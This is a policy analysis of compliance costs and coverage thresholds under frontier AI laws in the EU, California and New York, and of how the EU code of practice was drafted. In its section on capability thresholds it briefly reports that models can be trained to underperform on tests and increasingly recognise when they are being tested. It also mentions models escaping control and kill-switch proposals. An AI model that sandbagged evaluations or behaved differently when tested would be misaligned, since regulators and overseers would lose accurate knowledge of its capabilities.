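Compliance costs about 1.7 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest, but the investment is 33 times as large, so compliance as a share of investment is about 19 times smaller. A nearly fixed cost produces this pattern, but the size of the gap depends on how the analysts measured investment. They counted the full price of the chips, although a developer can use the same chips for many models. If each set of chips serves five models, compliance is about 1.8% of investment for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest, a gap of less than six times.

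The analysts also assumed that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, half of what OpenAI spent in 2022. A start-up that spent €5 million on staff would invest about €24 million in a 10^24 model, and the same compliance bill would be 3.4% of that. A company that already has a quality management system can also reuse much of it for its next model, while a newcomer with one model has to recover the whole cost from that model.

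The Future Society called the costs negligible and recommended binding requirements for models from 10^24 FLOP, stricter than those the negotiators were considering. Its assumptions about salaries and repeat evaluations raise its cost estimate, but its omissions lower it. The estimate excludes work that leading companies already did, such as testing their models for dangerous behaviour and training them not to produce harmful speech. Incumbents have already paid for that work, but a newcomer may have to start from nothing. The estimate also leaves out data governance, cybersecurity, the summary of copyrighted training data and any delay to a model's release.

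### What would reporting to the US government have cost?

In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and on very large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024). A company would tell the department what it planned for the next six months, then have 30 days to answer questions about its training, its security, who owns its models' parameters and its safety test results.

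The department estimated that all of this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, across zero to 15 companies. It concluded that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses, because only "well-resourced technology companies" had that much computing power. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would need 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's time. At $150 an hour, that is about $50,000 a year per company.

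The notice does not explain where the 5,000 hours came from. The department had already sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024, so it could have asked them how long their answers took.

Industry groups objected that the figure was too low. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, wrote that the department "vastly underestimates" the work. It asked for reports once or twice a year and said the rule left the meaning of "training" unclear. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and also concluded that the figure was too low, because each report would need engineers, safety testers, business forecasters and lawyers. It mistook 333 hours for the department's maximum per company. That is the minimum, since 5,000 hours split among only five companies would be 1,000 each. Neither group offered its own estimate, although their members were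 in the best position to supply one.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. So there is no record of quarterly reporting under the rule to compare with the estimate.

### Asking language models for a second opinion

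Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, tried a different check. Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that each rule would take. Besides the Commerce rule, he used two draft California rules that apply to businesses in general. One would make businesses assess the risks of how they handle personal data, and the other covers automated decisions. His results for the first year, in hours for each company, were:

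| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 380 | 1,140 |
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 480–730 | 450–640 |

Rinehart's numbers do not quite support his conclusion that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the government did. ChatGPT's estimate for the Commerce rule was below the official one, and Grok's was only 14% above it. The evidence is stronger for costs in later years, where all three models' estimates for California's rules were much higher than the state's. In a later article, Rinehart wrote that the models' first-year estimates were usually close to the official ones.

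A deeper problem with the method is that the language models' estimates don't come from experience filling in the forms, and nobody has checked them against the hours a real company spent. The models may also have been trained on the same official documents and industry complaints that the test was meant to check. Rinehart concedes that the estimates are "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

His doubts about official figures are better supported. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal estimates of paperwork burden and found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Errors that large in both directions are evidence that an official estimate may well be wrong, but not that it is too low.

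In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) also used this method on New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, as it stood in June 2025. He estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. One of his models used rates of $150 to $250 an hour for senior legal and technical staff, which would put the first year's cost between $160,000 and $700,000. Even the higher figure is about 0.5% of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing. If these estimates are roughly right, the paperwork alone will not keep a serious competitor from reaching the frontier.

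### Do rules on uses cost more than rules on models?

Model-based rules apply to anyone who develops a model above some threshold, while use-based rules apply to anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring. Some critics of frontier laws prefer use-based rules because they leave developers free to experiment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues in response that use-based rules can be much more burdensome because they reach many more people and companies.

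Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar services. They argue that a business might have had to write both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They imagine a small business in this position, but they also say the bill exempted users that the federal government classes as small businesses, so the burden would have fallen on somewhat larger companies.

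Ball and Ramakrishnan give no cost figures, but California's regulator has published some. Its rules on automated decision technology require businesses to tell people before using it for important decisions, let them opt out in many cases, and explain a decision on request. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated for the state what it would cost businesses to comply with the first draft. They assumed that a software developer would work on compliance for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours. At $91.14 an hour, that is $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year.

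The first-year cost estimate of $835 million is an average of three scenarios, in which 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law use the technology, because the actual number was not known. The hours were also largely a judgement, based on what industry experts had said about other parts of the package.

In May 2025 the regulator narrowed the rules to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a significant decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates that 10% of the covered businesses, or 5,233, will have to comply, at a total cost of $448 million over ten years. That is about $8,600 a year for each business. The 10% is again the agency's own judgement, but the narrower definition clearly removed most of the cost.

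The same package includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and the changes cut its total ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. The National Law Review (2025) reported that the revision would save businesses about $2.25 billion, or 64%, in the first year. The audits account for 71% of the remaining cost, so it would be misleading to present the cost of the whole package as the cost of AI regulation.

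The package took effect on 1 January 2026, but its automated decision rules start on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The actual cost of those rules will not be known for some time.

The official estimates may be too low for small firms. Behnke and colleagues priced the work at the wages of a firm's own employees, but many small firms have no software developer and would have to hire a contractor. Rinehart found a market rate of $395 an hour for such work, more than four times the official wage. At that rate, 240 to 360 hours would cost $95,000 to $142,000.

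His total for the first draft is less convincing. Using the state's numbers, he estimates that the automated decision rules would cost $18 billion to $28 billion over ten years. But $835 million in the first year, plus nine years at the state's highest continuing estimate of $250 million a year, comes to only $3.1 billion. His range also exceeds the state's $9.7 billion estimate for the entire original package.

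Use-based rules may cost more overall than frontier AI rules, depending on how many models developers release and what the rules require. The Commerce Department expected its rule to reach at most 15 companies. If each released one 10^26 FLOP model a year and paid the €1.41 million (about $1.5 million) that The Future Society estimated, the total would be $23 million a year. California's final rules on automated decisions will cost about $45 million a year, roughly twice as much. If each company released two such models a year, the totals would be about equal. If the companies only had to file the Commerce Department's reports, they would pay about $1 million a year in total.

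California is also just one state, and similar use-based rules across the country would cost several times as much. A developer could use one safety evaluation everywhere, however, if every state accepted it. The first draft of California's use-based rules would have cost, in its first year, more than 30 times the $23 million for model-based rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan are therefore right about broad use-based rules, and probably right about narrow ones if many states adopt them.

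AB 1018, a broader bill that California legislators considered in 2025, suggests how high the cost could go. According to Rinehart's account of the state's analysis, UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to pay $42 million at first and $24 million a year afterwards. The initial cost for this one user of AI would be almost twice the $23 million for all 15 developers.

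The total cost is a poor guide to entrenchment, though, because the two kinds of rule burden different companies. A model-based rule imposes large costs on a few developers, while a use-based rule imposes smaller costs on thousands of their customers. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that the whole California package would affect 6,915 to 27,659 small businesses, at an initial cost of $6,058 to $38,225 each. A customer that pays a few thousand dollars a year for AI services may stop using them for decisions the rules cover, and developers of every size would then lose sales.

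Rules for models and rules for users also guard against different harms. An employer can check whether a hiring tool discriminates, but it cannot tell whether the model behind the tool learned during training to deceive people. A government that replaced model-based rules with rules for users would therefore not get the same protection.

### When every state writes its own law

None of these estimates includes the cost of complying with several laws at once. If two laws have nearly the same requirements, complying with the second adds little cost. Behnke and colleagues noted that businesses already subject to European or Colorado privacy law face largely similar risk assessment requirements, but left the resulting savings out of their estimate. If the laws differ, a company has to repeat part of the work for each state.

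The cost of following many state laws depends on how much they overlap. Suppose that complying with the first state's law costs $1 million and each further law adds 10% of that. Fifty laws would then cost $5.9 million. If each further law added 50%, they would cost $25.5 million. The first total would be a minor expense for a developer of MiniMax's size, but the second would equal 18% of its yearly spending on research computing. Most of the argument over state laws is about how much each further law adds, but nobody has measured this, and there is little evidence on whether 10% or 50% is closer.

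Two laws with the same threshold can cover different models. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that states might answer differently, such as whether to count computation used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat part of a failed run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate its training data. A state that counts both would put the model at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above a 10^26 threshold, while a state that counts only the training would put it below.

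A developer that is unsure whether the rules apply to it has to pay lawyers to find out. It may also have to prove its answer, since Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to investigate companies that stay just below the threshold. A large company can ask lawyers it already employs, but a small one will probably have to buy the advice or train a smaller model than it wanted to.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* called California's package an undue burden on interstate commerce and cited the state's own estimate of $1.2 billion in direct costs. That estimate covers only one state's rules, most of which concern cybersecurity, and does not show how much businesses would save if all states had the same rules.

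### What start-ups said in June 2026

Start-up founders raised the same worry at a roundtable that Axios held in New York on 3 June 2026. Josh Schwartz, the chief executive of Phaselaw, said it becomes "nearly impossible" for an organisation to comply with every privacy law that applies to it. John Dearie, president of the Center for American Entrepreneurship, called a patchwork of 50 state standards confusing and dangerous. Dmitri Mirakyan, a co-founder of Creed, said he saw many attempts to use regulation to raise the barrier to entry.

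The American Innovators Network sponsored the roundtable, and one of its advisers told the participants that the network wanted "little tech" to have a voice in policymaking. That sponsorship makes the event a poor guide to how common the complaints are among start-ups, though they may still be true. Schwartz was also talking about privacy laws, which can apply to almost any company with customers' data. A start-up that builds products on another company's model has no training run to report under a frontier law. Even at this event, Mirakyan said the most valuable AI legislation would help people change careers.

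The participants also feared that regulators would let the largest technology companies use a frontier model before anyone else. Mehdi Jamei, the chief executive of Veris AI, said that start-ups should get access before the public does. Compliance estimates leave out this cost because a start-up can lose customers this way without having to comply with anything. If a model stays ahead of its competitors for six months, a company that gets it two months early has it to itself for a third of that time.

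Early access can serve a safety purpose if the first users are looking for faults, or repairing their own systems before attackers get the same model. Large companies are an obvious choice for that work because many people depend on their systems. But a company that receives a model for security testing can also learn how to build products with it. A regulator could limit this advantage by allowing only security work during the early period, or by giving some places to small firms. Both would take the regulator some effort, but neither would require start-ups to file more than an application.

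## Which developers do today's laws cover?

Most AI start-ups, including many that train their own models, have no duties under the laws written for frontier AI. The most important of these laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the general-purpose model provisions of the European Union's AI Act. All three cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them. Duties under the two American laws also depend on revenue, which exempts smaller companies from most requirements.

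### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner.

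Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model. The required information is easy to supply: a website address, contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If someone may die or be seriously injured, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

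A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, and protects unreleased models from theft. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. Without this last duty, a company could avoid scrutiny of its strongest model by never releasing it.

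The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. A frontier model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law but risks no civil penalty under it. Employees can still sue a company of any size for retaliation.

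The legislature noted that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that passes $500 million in revenue may have to write its first framework, but it can afford to. Even at The Future Society's highest estimate, about $1.5 million per model, compliance for one model a year would cost 0.3% of that revenue. The French employment laws gave firms a much stronger reason to stay small, because they cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

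### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), has nearly the same definitions and thresholds as SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

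The remaining differences mostly make New York stricter. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Repeat violations can cost a large frontier developer $3 million each. But the act has no whistleblower protections, exempts academic research at New York's universities, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Gluck also points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's regulators can write rules to implement the act, while California's law relies on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions.

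New York also requires large frontier developers to register. Each must file a statement naming its main owners, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus an amount equal to its unpaid fees. The regulator will publish the names of registered companies, which should give the public its first official list of large frontier developers.

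The fee could favour the largest companies, depending on how the regulator divides it. The act requires "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify what they should be proportional to. If the regulator cost $5 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, a developer with $600 million in revenue would pay 0.17% of its revenue, and one with $40 billion would pay 0.0025%. Dividing the bill in proportion to revenue would make these percentages equal. The sums are small either way, but the choice will matter more if lawmakers later fund a larger regulator this way.

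### The European Union's wider net

The EU covers many more models than either state. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two levels of duties. The basic level applies to general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10^23 operations. Their developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The heavier level applies to models with "systemic risk", those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. Their developers must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

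EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model lacks those capabilities, but the heavier duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A company's revenue does not affect which level of duties applies.

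These duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed some other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but left these duties in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a law covers. Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded 10^26 operations as of May 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The three were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more fell between 10^25 and 10^26.

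| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act, systemic risk (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Computation threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the heavier duties | $500 million for the heavier duties | None |
| Main duties | Safety framework, release reports, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, release reports, registration | Model testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity, documentation |
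| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Regulator's fees | None | A share of the regulator's costs | None |
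| Exemptions | None for universities | University research | None for open-weight models |
| Companies covered | Two, on Epoch AI's estimates | Two, on Epoch AI's estimates | 5 to 15, as the drafters of the EU's code expected |

The two penalty systems treat small companies very differently. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer with €50 million in revenue could therefore lose 30% of it, ten times the share that a large company risks. Regulators need not impose the maximum, but investors have to consider it. The American penalties do not apply to a company of that size. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty would equal about 13 minutes of sales.

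### How California's law became narrower

SB 53 replaced a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million in computing to train. It also covered versions of those models that another developer fine-tuned (trained further for some purpose) at a cost of at least $10 million. According to CSIS, the bill went further than the EU's negotiators had ever considered.

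Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Three months later he signed SB 53, written by the same legislator as the vetoed bill.

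The new law dropped several of the old bill's duties:

- Developers no longer had to be able to shut a model down completely, a requirement often called a kill switch.
- Companies that rent out large computing clusters no longer had to check who their customers were.
- Developers got 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most serious incidents.

The amount of property damage that counts as catastrophic rose from $500 million to $1 billion. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. The final text instead requires large developers only to disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

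SB 53 did little about the problem that Newsom had raised. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and limited the heavier duties to developers with revenue above a set amount, so a small developer with a dangerous model has even fewer duties than it would under the old threshold alone. Lawmakers also dropped a provision that would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose catastrophic risks. The enacted law acknowledges that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that California may then need new legislation.

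On paper, the cuts helped small newcomers as well as the leading companies. Cloud providers would have had to spend money checking their computing customers, and they would probably have passed some of the cost on to those customers. This does not settle whether the leaders' lobbying caused the cuts.

### What California added in 2026

California Governor Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him in the 2026 session, according to The National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*. Many regulate uses of AI in areas such as chatbots, health care and decisions about employees. Two, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the outside auditors who might check a frontier developer's work.

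SB 813 lets California accredit independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the system voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 is compulsory, but only for auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state and have no interest in the company that could bias the result.

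Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, but SB 813 gives them a reason to. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider an audit, although the audit does not settle the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes this as possible protection from liability. Large companies can easily afford an audit but small ones may not be able to, so even a voluntary scheme can favour incumbents. SB 813 reduces this disadvantage slightly by requiring the state to accept earlier audits that meet substantially similar requirements.

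Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state officials to consider going further. Their recommendations, due by 16 November 2026, were to cover placing auditors inside frontier companies, having auditors verify the companies' safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" whose operation the government would verify. The state was therefore again considering a version of the duty that Newsom rejected in 2024.

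### Two ways for a fixed threshold to fail

A threshold of 10^26 operations covers more companies as computation gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of that size costs $100 million today and computation gets 30% cheaper each year. After three years the run costs $34 million, and many more companies can afford it. SB 1047 would not have covered them, because it also set a spending threshold of $100 million. SB 53 has no spending threshold, so they would all be frontier developers, though those with little revenue would escape the heavier duties. The EU has no revenue test, so each of these companies would have to meet every duty or persuade the Commission that its model was not among the most capable.

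Better training methods cause the opposite error. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the European threshold. Both rates are illustrative, but if the two trends continue together, a fixed threshold will cover a growing number of ordinary developers while missing models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

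In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier. The American laws don't require Anthropic to publish a report on any of these smaller models, even if a larger Claude model makes it a frontier developer. Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company could choose not to.

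It matters whether Kaplan's figure includes all the training that the laws count. California and New York count any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to the model. The EU counts cumulative computation and treats a company's own later training as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed on the LessWrong forum in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The models therefore appear to fall below the American threshold even with their later training included.

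Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, gives a reason to think the threshold is still useful. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, perhaps 3 × 10^26 in one case. If new methods are about three times as efficient, matching that model would still take roughly 10^26. On these guesses, the threshold still covers the best models but not those just behind them. After another threefold improvement, though, a developer could match today's best with about 3 × 10^25 operations, so the American laws would have to change quickly to keep up.

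A computation threshold can also favour the leading companies, because more efficient training can keep a model below it. Suppose the leader trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a rival whose methods are half as efficient needs 1.6 × 10^26 to build an equally capable one. The American laws then cover the rival's model but not the leader's, although the two are equally dangerous. The rival has light duties if its revenue is below $500 million and full duties if it is above. EU law covers both models.

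### Who counts as the developer of a modified model?

Many newcomers start from someone else's open-weight model and train it further, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch. EU guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if its own training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that a company above that threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the original model carried systemic risk, in which case the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

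The one-third rule protects most small developers, but it can treat similar companies differently. Suppose two start-ups each use 1.5 × 10^25 operations to improve an existing model. The first starts from a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, so its limit is 10^25 and every duty applies to it. The second starts from a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, so its limit is 2 × 10^25 and no duties apply to it, even though its finished model is probably more capable. The rule therefore gives start-ups a reason to build on the largest model they can find.

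The American laws may leave a gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above the threshold. But both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of computation on the model, and neither company did. On this reading nobody has to report on the model, although a court might read the definition differently.

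Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, probably in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, but legislators later removed that provision. CSIS argues that naming one technique might not have solved the problem, because developers could find another way to make small models powerful. A large developer must still report on a larger model that is above the threshold, even if it keeps that model for internal use, but the smaller model that the public uses can fall outside the law.

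### Computation, revenue, spending or capability?

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. No type of threshold does well on all three criteria.

Computation is the easiest measure to predict, because a developer plans a training run before paying for it, but it is much harder for outsiders to check. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, then concluded from Kaplan's statement that several of them had probably used less than 10^26. A regulator who relied on such estimates could have applied the law to the wrong models. A computation threshold burdens companies that train large models, whatever their income. They can avoid it by becoming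 more efficient, which is good for everyone, or by stopping just below the threshold, which may be neither safe nor useful.

Revenue is simple, and accountants already check it. A revenue threshold puts the burden on companies that can pay, which makes it the best protection for small entrants. But revenue has little connection with danger. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing is exempt from California's heavier duties. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that grows from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 is not a large frontier developer until 2028, by which time a frontier model from 2027 can be out of date.

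SB 53 and the RAISE Act count affiliates' revenue toward their thresholds, so a large company cannot easily escape them by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. Neither law counts the revenue of an investor that lacks control, so a company could pay for most of a laboratory's work and still leave it below the $500 million revenue threshold, as long as the deal gives nobody control of the laboratory.

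Michigan's HB 4668, a bill still under consideration in mid-2026, would cover developers that spent more than $100 million on computing to develop models in the past 12 months and at least $5 million on the model in question. It would cover well-funded start-ups with no revenue, as well as models that cost as little as $5 million from companies that spend heavily overall. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in about a year, but only about $32 million of that went on final training runs, so it would pass the $100 million threshold only if experiments counted. Spending is also hard for outsiders to check, and a large company that owns its chips can make a training run look cheaper than it would be for a start-up renting chips at market prices.

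The laws are meant to address what models can do, since a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon is not made more dangerous by being expensive to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives evidence that measures of training can mislead about capability. The paper responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree to limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is well ahead of its o3 model on that measure, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general ability, and GPT-4.5 scores only 137. GPT-4.5 is also one of the three models above 10^26 operations on Epoch AI's list, and o3 is not on the list. A threshold of 140 on the ability index would instead cover o3 but not GPT-4.5.

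Before training, a developer cannot be sure whether its model will exceed a capability threshold, so investors face the uncertainty that can stop a newcomer with a thin margin. Someone also has to pay to test models that turn out to be harmless. The company can influence the result by choosing the tests or by training a model to do badly on them, and Kaplan notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A general index is also a poor guide to particular dangers, since a small model that specialises in biology could score poorly overall and still help someone make a weapon.

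The American laws use computation and revenue to determine which companies they cover, and capability thresholds apply only after that. Each large frontier developer sets its own thresholds in its safety framework and can be fined for breaking its own commitments. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that commits to stopping a release at the first sign of danger takes on more legal risk than one that commits only to reviewing the release.

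EU law classifies models by capability. It presumes that a model trained with enough computation is highly capable, but either side can challenge that presumption. A developer can argue that its large model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a small model that is dangerous. This is a better way to find dangerous models, but an established company with lawyers and testers will find it easier to argue its case than a newcomer will. The Commission can also only designate a model whose abilities it knows about. If a start-up with no revenue built one of the world's most capable models using 9 × 10^24 operations, too few to trigger the presumption, it would have no duty to tell the Commission that the model was unusually capable. The Commission would have to find out some other way.

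## Who has written the rules so far?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not tell them which tests to run or when a risk is low enough. EU lawmakers usually leave such details to technical standards bodies. Prović (2025) points out in *From Code to Compliance* that standards can take years to write, and the duties were due to begin in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office therefore had independent experts write a code of practice in the meantime, with comments from companies, campaigners, academics and governments. The code is the main example so far of multi-stakeholder governance in frontier AI.

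Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs can show that it complies with the act by following the code. A company that doesn't sign must devise its own methods and show that they work equally well. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) expect this to take extensive effort. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

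### How the experts drafted the code

The AI Office invited organisations to take part in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting online on 30 September. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they included model developers, companies that build products on other firms' models, industry associations, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. Representatives of EU governments also followed the work, and public bodies from other countries attended as observers.

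The AI Office chose thirteen experts from applicants to lead four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered how to assess serious risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies manage risk internally. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on internal management, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. The experts wrote the text, and everyone else could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks.

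Drafts of the EU's AI code of practice came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final text, but it appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. On 1 August, the AI Office and the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative, published their assessment of the code, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025).

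Prović, who works at the AI Office, considers this method more open than the traditional one, because standards bodies usually allow little public input and their participation fees can exclude small organisations. But Prović warns of tokenism, in which organisers invite people and then ignore them.

### Access that only model developers had

In each drafting round, the AI Office invited model developers to workshops with the experts, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says this was because the code was mainly addressed to them. This is sensible up to a point, since an expert who has never trained a large model needs to know whether a proposed test is feasible.

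Other participants had much less contact with the experts. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. It reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops, which implies a total of just over 30. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations. The remaining 350 or so had to submit questions through an online tool before each meeting, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. These organisations could not unmute themselves or post comments during meetings.

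The AI Office had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops with all participants, but several participants told the investigators that it never did. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one attendee said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Many of the sources are anonymous, and both campaign groups exist partly to oppose corporate lobbying. However, the Commission's own timetable confirms that developers had reached their fourth round of workshops by March 2025.

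In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers. They did outnumber the developers, but the developers spent much more time with the people drafting the code.

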